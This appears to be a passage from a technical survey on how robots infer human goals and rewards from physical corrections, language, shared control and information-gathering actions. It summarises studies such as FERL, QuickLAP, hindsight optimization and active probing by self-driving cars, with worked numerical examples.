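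Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. They did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.0964), but the researchers expect some loss with ordinary users. Even with these features, FERL learned a better reward than the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

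The experimenters told people which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot arm can identify what bothered them and demonstrate it. Something like comfort would be hard to show by moving an arm. The researchers also had to train each network on positions alone or orientations alone, because networks given both picked up accidental patterns, so a designer would need some idea of what kind of feature was missing.

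A false alarm also makes more work for the person teaching this robot. If the robot mistakes a clumsy push for a sign of a missing feature, the person has to provide ten unnecessary traces. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the longer journal version, adds a setting without this problem, in which people teach each feature separately before they teach the reward.

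### Learning a reward without preset features

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey do not use a feature list. Their robot trains three neural networks to score each state directly and averages the scores. It learns from demonstrations, corrections and preferences (a person's rankings of motions they have watched).

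The robot turns all three kinds of feedback into comparisons. It makes slightly distorted copies of a demonstration and learns to score the original higher. It learns to score a correction above both the motion it replaced and distorted copies of the correction. This assumes more than the coactive rule does, because the correction must be better than similar motions, not just the original plan. A person who can't reach across the table will break this assumption every time, and Mehta and Losey list such persistent bias as a limitation.

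In the user study, 15 people taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup near the table, stay away from the person, or scoop and pour, with five people per task. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The process took about ten minutes. The learning method had a significant effect on regret (F(3,12) = 6.942, p < 0.05). The new method did better than two of the three alternatives on every task, but it did better than the third, which imitates the person's movements directly, only on staying away from the person. The new method was also the only one that received all three kinds of feedback, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from the algorithm and how much from the variety of feedback.

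Mehta and Losey also used simulated people to compare their method with FERL and the coactive rule, which learns only the weights of known features. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. The table compares the new method's final regret with that of the other two.

| Task | All features known | One feature missing | No features known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near the table | Similar to both | Lower than FERL, similar to coactive | Lower than both |
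| Avoid the laptop | Higher than FERL, similar to coactive | Lower than both | Lower than both |
| Keep the cup upright | Higher than both | Lower than both | Lower than both |

As one would expect, a correct list of features saves the robot from having to learn what matters, while an incomplete list misleads it. The comparison with FERL is harder to interpret because Mehta and Losey describe FERL's training data in two different ways. They write in one place that FERL received ten extra traces for each missing feature, and in another that it tried to learn the feature from the first four interactions, which would have given it much less data.

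In another of their simulations, a robot that learns feature weights received one demonstration and then ten preferences from each of 500 simulated people. When the robot lacked one of the three features, it performed worse as it received more preferences, because it attributed each preference to the features it had.

A network that can represent almost any reward can fit a misleading correction as easily as a good one. Mehta and Losey can't guarantee that the learned motion will be safe around people unless a designer adds limits on speed or position. Their method also takes minutes of teaching over repeated attempts, so it loses some of the advantage of correcting the current motion immediately with a push.

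### Naming the feature in words

A person who pushes an arm away from a laptop could also just mention the laptop. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a push with a spoken or written comment. A language model picks out the features that the comment concerns, suggests a change μ to each weight, and rates its confidence. For each weight, combining the two sources gives:

change = (ΔΦ + μ/s_L) / (1/s_P + 1/s_L)

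ΔΦ is how much the push changes the feature. The variance s_L is large when the language model is unsure, and s_P is close to zero for features the comment isn't about. With no useful comment, the update is s_P × ΔΦ, which is the earlier rule with s_P as the learning rate.

Suppose the robot does have a laptop feature, and a push raises distance from the laptop by 0.6 and closeness to the table by 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the push alone raises the laptop weight by 0.3 and the table weight by 0.15. If the person adds "stay away from the laptop", s_P for the table might fall to 0.005. The table weight then rises by no more than 0.0015, unless the language model's output indicates otherwise.

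Abi Nader and colleagues tested QuickLAP on robotic manipulation and in a driving simulator. They report that it cut the error in the learned reward by over 70% compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining pushes and language. Participants in their user studies also found QuickLAP easier to understand and preferred the behavior it learned. But QuickLAP only chooses among existing features, so it would not help a robot whose features don't include one for laptops.

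*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that can create the missing feature. If a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the current features cover that instruction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes code to measure it. It can also broaden the feature to cover other electronics and remove features that no longer matter. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the features' weights.

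In a simulated grid world, an older method that only adds features scored a perfect 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. A score of 0 means the worst possible path. Adding a feature may therefore be enough for the mug and the laptop, and FLEX's other operations matter more when the list is wrong in other ways. The researchers also tested FLEX on a seven-joint arm and with real people's comments, and report that it consistently earned higher rewards than other ways of editing features. They used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

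These methods still depend on what the robot can perceive. FERL's network takes object positions as input, and FLEX's code requires the laptop's position. If the laptop is missing from the robot's description of the scene, neither traces nor words can produce a feature that measures the distance to it.

FLEX does not learn from pushes. *TATIC* notes that other recent systems combining physical feedback with language-model planners often treat a correction as a trigger for changing the goal, without inferring what the push shows about the task or the motion. A robot could use a low β̂ to detect that it can't explain a push, ask the person what was wrong, write a feature from the answer, and use the push to set the feature's weight. Researchers have tested each step, but neither QuickLAP nor FLEX combines them all.

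## How can a robot infer a goal while both partners are acting?

In the mug example, the robot carries out its own plan and the person steps in only when the plan is wrong. In many other tasks, both partners act the whole time. For example, a person may steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot helps, or the two may hold the same object or work through a row of boxes together.

When a person and a robot both control an arm, only the person's contribution to the movement is evidence of what the person wants. If the arm moves 5 centimetres towards a cup, for example, the person may have contributed 1 centimetre and the robot 4. A joystick gives the robot the person's input directly, and a camera can track the person's hand when the partners work on separate boxes. When both push on the same arm, the robot has to estimate the person's force, and the estimate is subject to the measurement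 errors described earlier.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, consider a person steering an arm towards one of several objects on a table. The robot does not know the person's goal, g, which stays fixed. They assume the person steers as though the robot were not helping, and is noisily rational as before, with costs in place of rewards. An input that adds 1 to the cost of reaching the goal is 37% as probable as the best input.

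The robot then uses the QMDP average to pick the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Far from any object, each moment of travel has the same cost whatever the goal, so each object in effect pulls the arm with a strength equal to its probability. Suppose two cups are equally likely and lie 30 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The sideways pulls cancel, but the forward pulls add up to 87% of full strength, so the robot can help a great deal without knowing which cup the person wants. If the arm is directly between the cups, the pulls cancel when the cups are equally likely, but odds of 80 to 20 leave a pull of 60% of full strength towards the more likely cup.

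The usual alternative is to predict one goal and help only once confidence in that prediction is high enough. In the version that Javdani and colleagues used for comparison, confidence was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest object, and zero beyond D. If D were 20 centimetres, the robot would give no help at 25 centimetres, and its confidence would be 50% at 10 centimetres. A person heading for either of the two cups would have to steer alone for most of the part of the route that leads towards both.

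### Mistaking help for evidence

Several earlier goal predictors use only the arm's starting and current positions. This saves computation and works if the person alone moved the arm. But Javdani and colleagues point out that it creates positive feedback when the robot is helping, because the robot moves the arm towards the goal it predicts and then treats that movement as evidence for its prediction.

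Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting the left cup. The person lets go of the joystick, and the robot drifts left. If the robot treats each stretch of drift as twice as likely when the person wants the left cup, three stretches raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 12:1, a probability of 0.92, even though the person has given no input.

To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues multiply together the probabilities of the person's inputs, u, and leave out the robot's actions:

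P(g | inputs) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × P(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

In the example, the belief now stays at 0.6 until the person moves the joystick.

But the arm's position, x, is still in the formula, and the robot helps determine it. Javdani and colleagues make the cost fall linearly to zero near an object, so that the robot eases off and the person can adjust the grasp. Lingering near an object therefore has a low cost if that object is the goal, so the robot counts lingering as evidence for that goal. Suppose the cost per time step is 0.1 far from the goal and 0.05 where the arm is hovering. Each step without input then multiplies the odds in favour of the nearby object by about 1.05. The robot updates its belief 50 times a second, so after one second the odds have grown by a factor of about 12, even if the robot brought the arm there.

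Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used an automated search to find a failure of this kind. Their program generated 10,000 simulated scenarios per run, varying the positions of the bottles and the errors in the person's steering, and kept those in which the arm took longest. As expected, the arm sometimes went to the wrong bottle when the steering was poor. It also got stuck when the steering was nearly perfect, if the person wanted a bottle directly behind the other one. The arm reached the front bottle, inferred with high confidence that this was the goal, and stopped.

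The simulated person's inputs grew weaker near each point on their route, so the robot's pull could cancel them. A real person could free the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have to work against the robot. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis stopped the cost from falling near objects, the arm reached the right bottle in both kinds of scenario. They also suggest shrinking the region of falling cost when objects are close together, or allowing some probability that the person changes their mind.

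The same search revealed a worse fault in blending, which averages the person's command with the robot's. If the person steers left around an obstacle while the robot steers right, the averaged command can send the robot straight into it. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions.

### Faster help, mixed reactions

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimization with blending in a study of ten people with robotics experience. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup once with each method. People finished sooner with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

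People did not like hindsight optimization more than blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 4.10 for hindsight optimization and 4.90 for blending. When asked to choose between the two, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), they averaged 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant with so few people, but they felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One person who had noticed that hindsight optimization was faster still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

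In the recordings, people used the robot's help in different ways. One person who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the task and gave no input along one of the three directions of movement, because the robot was already going the right way. Another, who preferred blending, often opposed the robot's motion. The robot would have moved in much the same way if it had known this person's goal for certain, so the problem was probably how it planned to reach the goal, which a belief over goals cannot correct.

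In the longer journal version, Javdani and colleagues added a harder task. People used a joystick to line up a robot arm's fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick had only two axes, so people had to switch between three modes to control all six directions of movement. The researchers recruited 23 people without disabilities and analysed data from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite itself.

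With blending, the robot gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, whereas people using hindsight optimization finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds. They also succeeded more often than with blending (p = 0.0498) or direct control (p = 0.021), and eight of the 22 never switched modes. This time people liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control.

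Javdani and colleagues think opinion changed because of when the help came. Turning the fork to point downwards was the tedious part, and it came at the start, before the blending robot was confident enough to help. In the grasping task, people could steer the hand near an object, and blending would then turn the hand for them. The long wait also depends on how confidence was measured. The blending robot used distance, so the 29.4 seconds are the time people took to get near the food. A blending robot that used the probabilities of the goals might have started helping sooner.

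More autonomy was not always better. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but people on average ranked it below direct control, although the difference was not significant. One person complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimization also failed when the camera misjudged a bite's position. The person tried to adjust the fork, but the robot kept pulling it back to the position the camera had estimated. The true position was not on the robot's list of goals, which is the same kind of problem as in the last section.

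### Working on separate boxes

In a third study, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped them. The person and robot could not comfortably work on the same box at once, so the robot had to infer which box the person would choose and go to another. The researchers analysed data from 26 of the 28 people they recruited, comparing hindsight optimization with two simpler methods. In one, the robot stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. In the other, it waited until it was 50% sure of the person's box, chose a different one, and did not check again until it had finished. They defined a collision as the robot's hand coming within 8 centimetres of the person's.

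| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time for the whole task | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

Hindsight optimization prevented every collision by continually updating its belief, but the team took longer. The comparison of times is not quite fair because the other two robots used a more refined motion planner. People spent less time waiting with hindsight optimization (0.46 seconds) than with the fixed order (1.62 seconds).

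Ratings of the robot depended on whether there had been a collision (p = 0.018), but otherwise did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.733). In trials without a collision, the fixed-order robot had the highest average rating, 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for hindsight optimization. People seem to have valued the robot's inference for keeping the robot out of their way, but otherwise seem not to have noticed it much.

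### Feeling where a partner wants to go

None of these people touched the robot to guide it. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (2017), Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues give evidence that people can infer a goal through touch. They analysed an experiment in which nine pairs of people followed a randomly moving target. Each person held a motorised handle and saw the target and their own cursor on a screen, but not their partner's cursor. In half of the ten one-minute trials, the motors linked the two handles with a virtual elastic band.

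Both partners tracked the target better when connected, including the more skilled one. It is easy to see why a weaker partner would gain from being pulled along by a better one, but harder to see why the better one would gain too. Takagi and colleagues simulated four explanations:

| What each partner does | Weaker partner | Better partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the force and tracks the target | Improves | Does not improve |
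| Follows the partner's hand when it is closer to the target | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Follows an average of the target and the partner's hand | Gets worse | Gets worse |
| Estimates the partner's target and combines it with their own | Improves | Improves |

The band had a stiffness of 120 newtons per metre, so a steady pull of 6 newtons meant that the partner's hand was 5 centimetres away. But the hand is still moving towards where the partner wants it to be. In the fourth model, each person infers the partner's estimate of the target's position from the partner's movement, using a model of how people track a target. Each person then averages that estimate with their own, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

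This is why a less accurate partner can still help. Suppose one person's estimates of the target are typically off by 2 centimetres and the partner's by 3. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average gives 69% of the weight to the better estimate and is typically off by about 1.7 centimetres.

Takagi and colleagues chose each model's two free parameters to fit the data, so a good fit alone would only weakly support the fourth model. They therefore programmed a robot to follow that model and connected the robot to 12 people. People tracked better with the robot whether its skill was above, equal to or below the average person's, and they improved about as much as with a human partner. After practising with the robot, they also tracked better on their own than ten people who had practised alone (p < 0.0001).

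However, both partners were chasing the same target. The experiment shows that force can convey an estimate of where a shared goal is, but a robot holding a mug has to learn what the person wants when their goals may differ. People in the experiment also felt a continuous pull for a minute at a time, which gave them far more evidence than a brief push would.

*Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement*, a later study by the same group, reports that a stronger connection gives a better estimate of the partner's target. A gap of 1 centimetre produces 1.2 newtons with the 120-newton-per-metre band but 0.3 newtons with a band a quarter as stiff, and the weaker force is easier to lose among other small forces. This complicates the choice of stiffness in impedance control, since a softer arm makes it harder for the person to feel where the robot is trying to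 go.

### Estimating how a partner steers

A person's force depends on both where they want to go and how strongly they respond to an error. If someone pulls with 6 newtons, they may be acting like a spring with a stiffness of 120 newtons per metre and a goal 5 centimetres away, or like a spring with a stiffness of 60 newtons per metre and a goal 10 centimetres away. Moving the arm 2 centimetres towards the goal distinguishes the two cases, because the force drops to 3.6 newtons in the first and 4.8 newtons in the second.

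*Differential game theory for versatile physical human-robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that estimates this response, called the person's control law, and adapts to it. An observer, an algorithm that estimates what sensors cannot measure directly, identifies the control law from the interaction. The robot then chooses its actions by solving a **differential game**, a model in which two players act continuously on the same system and each minimises their own cost.

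The robot's best response depends on how forcefully the person acts. Let x be the arm's distance from a shared goal, and let its rate of change be the sum of the two partners' commands. The person's command is −kx, so a larger k means a more forceful person. If the robot minimises 9x² plus the square of its own command, added up over time, its best command is −(√(k² + 9) − k)x. This gives −3x when the person is passive (k = 0) and only −x when the person is active (k = 4). The robot does less in the second case because the person does more, and the distance still shrinks faster. In a full game, the person would also adjust k in response to the robot.

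Li, Carboni and colleagues tested their controller in simulation and with human subjects. They report that the interaction was stable and that the partners could identify each other's control laws precisely and completed the task with minimum effort.

The game-theoretic approach drops the assumption, which hindsight optimization needs, that people steer as though the robot were not there. Later human-robot work, summarised on the French laboratory LURPA's *Life Sciences* page, also found that people adapt to a robot's behaviour in a way consistent with game theory. But a control law describes how a person acts on an error, and an error can only be defined relative to a goal. So hindsight optimization is the more natural choice when the main question is which of three cups the person wants.

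### Goals that are amounts

A goal can be an amount rather than a place. In *Learning Task Skills and Goals Simultaneously from Physical Interaction*, Chen, Mun and colleagues (2023) consider a robot that has to learn how much a person wants when the person takes hold of its hand while it pours. They assume that people pour aggressively when far from the desired amount and more cautiously as they approach it.

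The robot applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible target amounts. Suppose 100, 200 and 300 grams are equally likely. With 90 grams poured, the person tilts the container steeply, which has a probability of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 under the three goals. The goals' probabilities become 0.07, 0.40 and 0.53. At 190 grams the person slows down, which has a probability of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.3, and the probability of 200 grams rises to 0.66. The same tilt would mean something else at another stage, so the robot has to measure the amount poured as well as the person's force.

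Chen and colleagues also want the robot to infer which skill to use, such as shaking, tapping or stopping. Their robot complies whenever the person acts. This separates the two partners' contributions, so the robot does not have to work out what the person would have done if it had been pouring too. Like the update rule for the mug, their algorithm learns nothing when the person does nothing. They had not yet run a user study when they presented the method, so its accuracy with real people is still unknown.

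### Training the belief and the help together

In all these methods, a designer fixes the rule that turns inputs into a belief, and the robot then acts on the result. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train the two together in a system called BRACE. One part updates the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule, using the person's inputs. A neural network then takes the whole belief, the state and the distances to obstacles, and sets γ, the robot's share of control:

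action = (1 − γ) × person's command + γ × expert's command

The expert is a separate controller trained to reach goals efficiently. Training adjusts both the network and the part that computes the belief, based on whether the system succeeds or fails. Farhadi and colleagues found that a belief trained only to predict goals could be accurate and still make the robot help at the wrong moments, for instance by backing off in a narrow passage. The system succeeded in 81.5% of trials when the belief was fixed in advance, and in 94.9% when they started from the same belief and kept training it along with the network. This further training may make the belief a less accurate estimate of what the person wants, which matters if the robot shows it to the person or uses it for another task.

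Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor past obstacles to a target. The table compares it with four alternatives. DQN learns to assist without an explicit belief, and IDA intervenes only when it estimates that the expert's action is better than the person's.

| | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Person sets the robot's share | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
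| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

BRACE also did best in tests with simulated arms, but the people controlling them were simulated too. The experiments did not compare BRACE with hindsight optimization, so they do not show whether training the belief works better than averaging over goals with a fixed belief.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove that a robot should help less when it is less certain of the goal, assuming that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. BRACE behaved this way, raising its share from about 0.28 at the start of a trial to 0.74 later. This seems to contradict Javdani and colleagues, whose robot was most useful at the start. The disagreement comes from the proof's assumption, which fails when the possible goals require the same movement. If two cups lie ahead and the robot can reach either by moving forward, forward help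 is worth the same for both, so the robot has no reason to hold back while it is uncertain which cup is the goal.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, tie the robot's share directly to its uncertainty. They measure this by entropy, scaled so that H is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Many times a second, the robot plans a short movement that minimises, apart from a term for the hand's orientation:

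H × (distance from the person's commanded position)² + (1 − H) × (average squared distance from the goals, weighted by belief)

With six objects, H falls to 0.27 when one has a probability of 0.9 and the other five share the rest. But it also falls to 0.39 when two objects have a probability of 0.5 each. The robot then has 61% of the control even though it can't tell which of the two the person wants, and the formula moves it towards the midpoint between them. This helps while the arm is far away, but not once it is between the two objects.

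In their experiment, 20 people used a game controller to pick items out of a crowded container, while an eye tracker provided further evidence of their goals. With the new method, people took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two methods that share control according to distance. They rated the new method no differently from the faster of those two on control, predictability or workload, so once again people were much faster but not clearly more satisfied. Neither of the other methods used gaze, and Genua and colleagues have not yet tested their own without it, so the eye tracker may account for some of the improvement.

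Their paper's abstract describes the other source of evidence as the motion of the robot arm, but its section on inference describes it as the person's control input. The difference matters because a robot that learns from the arm's motion while helping to move it can make the feedback error. One could check which signal the robot uses by having the operator let go of the controller and look away halfway to an object. If the robot learns from the person's input, its confidence should then stop rising, but if it learns from the arm's motion, its confidence would keep rising as the arm moves.

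## How can a robot act so that the person's response tells it more?

The robots described so far learn from whatever the person does, but a robot can also affect what the person does next. It can take an **information-gathering action**, which it chooses partly because the person's response will reduce its uncertainty. For example, it might lower the mug slightly to feel whether the person stops pressing. To choose such actions well, the robot has to predict how much it would learn from each.

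### Measuring information in bits

Robots usually measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, which the last section used in a scaled form:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

The sum is over all possible objectives, and entropy is measured in bits. If two objectives are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. The **information gain** from a response is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. The robot can't know the response in advance, so it averages the gain over the possible responses, weighting each by its probability.

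Suppose a person is steering an arm towards one of two cups, and the robot considers each cup equally likely to be the goal. While the arm is far away, the person steers forward whichever cup they want, so the robot learns nothing and the information gain is 0 bits. Once the arm is between the cups, the person steers towards the one they want 90% of the time. The robot's belief then moves to 0.9 for one cup and 0.1 for the other, which reduces its entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

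The information gain falls quickly as responses become less reliable. At 75% reliability, one response gives only 0.19 bits, and two independent responses give 0.33 bits in total, which is still less than one response at 90%. A robot may therefore learn more by waiting for one clear response than by watching several ambiguous ones.

The gain also depends on what the robot already believes. If it gives the left cup a probability of 0.9, a response with 90% reliability provides 0.21 bits on average. The person will probably steer left, which raises the probability to 0.99. If they steer right instead, the probability drops to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A single response can therefore make the robot less certain, even though the expected entropy after a response is never higher than before it.

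### Adding a bonus for information

The most direct way to make a robot seek information is to reward it for doing so. In the form that Dragan gives, the robot chooses the actions that maximise:

task reward under the current estimate + λ × (H(b) − expected H(b′))

Here b′ is the belief after the person responds, and λ sets how much reward one bit of information is worth. Dragan explains that the researchers resorted to this explicit trade-off because exact POMDP solutions, which need no information bonus, are intractable with continuous states and actions.

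Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) developed this method in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* for a self-driving car that does not know whether another driver is attentive or distracted. For each short sequence of movements it could make, the car predicts how each type of driver would respond and what it would believe after each response. It then averages the entropy of those beliefs over the two types. After making the first movement of the best sequence, the car updates its belief and plans again. The paper's own formula puts λ on the task reward, so a larger λ there means less probing.

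The car predicts the driver's response by assuming that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few moments and reacts in the way that is best for them. Suppose the car nudges towards the driver's lane by n and the driver brakes by b. Let the driver's reward be −(b − cn)², where c is 0.8 for an attentive driver and 0.1 for a distracted one. The best response is to brake by cn, and under the noisily rational model the actual braking follows a bell curve centred on that value.

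With a nudge of 1, the predicted braking is 0.8 for an attentive driver and 0.1 for a distracted one. If the car chose the type whose prediction was closer to the braking it observed, it would be right 69% of the time. With a nudge of 3, the predictions are 2.4 and 0.3, and the car would be right 93% of the time. A larger nudge is more informative because it makes the two responses differ more, but it also brings the car closer to a driver who may not be looking. The task reward has to limit the nudge by penalising the risk of a collision.

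The car must also calculate how a small change to its plan would change the driver's response. The slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response, and after the plan changes slightly, it must also be zero at the new best response. Sadigh and colleagues use this condition to derive a formula for the change in response, which in the example is c units of braking for each unit of nudge. The planner can then improve its whole sequence of movements step by step instead of testing sequences at random.

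Without any hand-programmed probes, the car's planner found that it could test the other driver by nudging into their lane or braking slightly in front of them on a motorway, or by inching forward at a junction. An attentive driver would react to these actions, while a distracted one would carry on much as before. A car that learned passively stayed in its lane or waited at the junction, where both types of driver behaved alike.

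Sadigh and colleagues tested the method with eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They paid attention to the road in some drives and played a game on a phone in others. Averaged across the probing and passive cars, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both types of driver (p < 0.0001).

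The F statistic for that comparison was 1,444.8. A value this large from eight people probably means the analysis counted many moments of the same drive as separate observations, so it is weak evidence of how much other drivers would vary. The test also favoured the method because there were only two types of driver, and the experimenters made them very different.

The car adjusted its probes for safety. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less, or reversed to make room at the junction. Sadigh and colleagues claim only that the method estimates the driver's state better, not that it solves the original POMDP better. The longer journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that active information gathering improved efficiency as well as estimation.

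### What a passive robot cannot see

Sometimes a robot learns little by watching a person because its own behaviour keeps the person from showing what they want. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated an autonomous car with a driver behind it. Both vehicles started at 20 metres per second, but the driver wanted to travel at 25. While stuck behind a car at 20 metres per second, a driver who wants to go at 25 behaves much like one who wants to go at 20.

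The car considered 30 possible values for the driver's preferred speed. After 50 seconds, the passive version's most probable value was 19.86 metres per second, close to the car's own speed. For a version that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing, it was 23.56 metres per second. Probing reduced the error in the estimate from about 5.1 to 1.4 metres per second because it gave the driver a chance to reveal the preference.

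Wang and colleagues chose probes by how much they would change the robot's belief, not by how much they would reduce its uncertainty (entropy). The two measures can differ for a single response. If the probability of one of two goals falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the belief has almost reversed, but its entropy is unchanged. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.53 bits for this change.

Predicting each person's best response takes a lot of computation when there are many people, because the planner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced the inner problem with a neural network that predicts how people with different personalities walk around a robot. Their robot could then probe tens of people in real time. In simulation, active probing reduced the error in the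 robot's personality estimates by 29.2% and the uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive observation.

The robot's confidence therefore improved more than its accuracy, which may indicate overconfidence, though the two percentages measure different things. Ji and colleagues also had to make the robot less aggressive for people's comfort. Information gain includes no penalty for bothering someone, so the designer has to add one.

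### Letting the task decide when to probe

A bonus rewards every bit of information equally, but information helps with the task only if it could change what the robot does. In the earlier problem with two equally likely shelves, the right shelf earns 10, the wrong one earns 0, and a probe that reveals the right shelf has a penalty of 1. A robot using QMDP waits, because QMDP scores waiting at 9.5 and probing at 9.

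A bonus of 1 per bit raises the score of probing to 10, so the robot probes, as it should. Now suppose the person hardly cares which shelf the robot chooses, and the wrong shelf earns 9.8. Guessing then earns 9.9 on average, while probing still earns only 9. But the probe still provides 1 bit, so the bonus raises its score to 10 and the robot probes anyway.

| Planner | Wrong shelf earns 0 | Wrong shelf earns 9.8 |
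|---|---|---|
| QMDP | Waits | Chooses a shelf |
| QMDP with a bonus of 1 per bit | Probes | Probes |
| Planner that predicts its future beliefs | Probes | Chooses a shelf |
| Best action | Probe | Choose a shelf |

A bonus between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the best action in both cases, but an engineer would have to solve both problems to find that range.

The planner in the third row needs no bonus because it predicts what its belief will be after each possible response. If it probes, one response will indicate that the left shelf is correct and the other that the right shelf is, so it can choose correctly in either case. If it waits, it will still be undecided. Probing therefore has a higher expected reward when the choice of shelf matters. When the choice barely matters, knowing the correct shelf adds only 0.1 to the reward, which is less than the penalty of 1 for probing.

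**Dual control** accounts for an action's effect on both the task and what the controller will learn. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) call adding a bonus for information **explicit dual control** and planning with future beliefs **implicit dual control**. An exact implicit planner would probe only to the extent that probing improved its expected task performance. This requires solving the full POMDP, so the planner has to approximate the solution for anything larger than the shelf problem.

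Hu and Fisac use a **scenario tree** whose root is the current state and belief. Each branch represents one sample of the other driver's hidden preferences and behaviour. At the end of each branch, the planner updates the belief as if it had seen that behaviour and chooses a separate action for the new situation. It optimises the actions on all the branches together, carries out the one at the root, and builds a new tree at the next step.

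Both the responses and the updated beliefs depend on the robot's actions, so the optimiser can find an early action that makes the later branches easier to tell apart. To do this quickly, Hu and Fisac approximate the driver's behaviour with bell curves, for which the belief update has a simple formula. They also stop branching after a few steps. If each step had four branches, two steps would produce 16 scenarios, while six would produce 4,096. After the branching ends, the planner continues each scenario without predicting further learning.

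Hu and Fisac tested the implicit planner in simulated traffic. In one example, the robot car tried to overtake a driver without knowing which lane the driver preferred or how attentive they were. Hu and Fisac compared the implicit planner with one that had an information bonus and three that did not plan to learn. All five planners used the same costs and inference method, and each was run for 100 trials per parameter setting.

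The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting. The planner with a bonus also kept collisions low, but it consistently did worse on the driving task, even after the researchers tuned the bonus. In one trial, the implicit planner overtook the driver in 6 seconds. One of the planners that did not seek information was still stuck behind the driver after 10 seconds, because it never learned that the driver would make room.

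In another trial, the driver's lane preference switched after 6 seconds. The implicit planner had approached along the middle of the road, where the driver's reaction was informative and the car still had room to go either way. It avoided a collision, while all three planners without dual control crashed. The planner with a bonus reduced its uncertainty early but missed a more efficient route past the driver on the right.

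These results show the advantage of predicting future beliefs when the model of the person is accurate. Hu and Fisac generated the simulated drivers with the same kind of game-theoretic model that the planner used to predict them. A real driver might respond to a probe in a way that the planner's branches don't include.

The planner was also slow. On a desktop computer, each decision took an average of 0.48 seconds with one other driver and 4.03 seconds with three people nearby. The planner with a bonus took about as long, at 0.48 and 4.17 seconds. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so neither planner would have kept up with real traffic. A robot arm in contact with a person has even less time, and Hu and Fisac did not test one.

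### Leaving the revealing choice to the person

A robot can probe for a person's goal while still making progress on a shared task. It can do work that is useful for many of the goals the person might have, and leave them a choice that shows which one they do have. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call these situations **critical decision points**, where different goals call for different actions from the person.

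Suppose a person is making either a parfait or oatmeal, and the robot doesn't know which. Both need a spoon, but only the parfait needs sugar and only the oatmeal needs salt. If the robot fetches the spoon, the person still has to fetch the sugar or the salt, and the robot can infer the dish from that choice without taking any extra action.

To find critical decision points, Ghose and colleagues measure how much the goals disagree about the person's next action in a state s, given the history h of earlier actions:

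M(s, h) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over every pair of goals i and j

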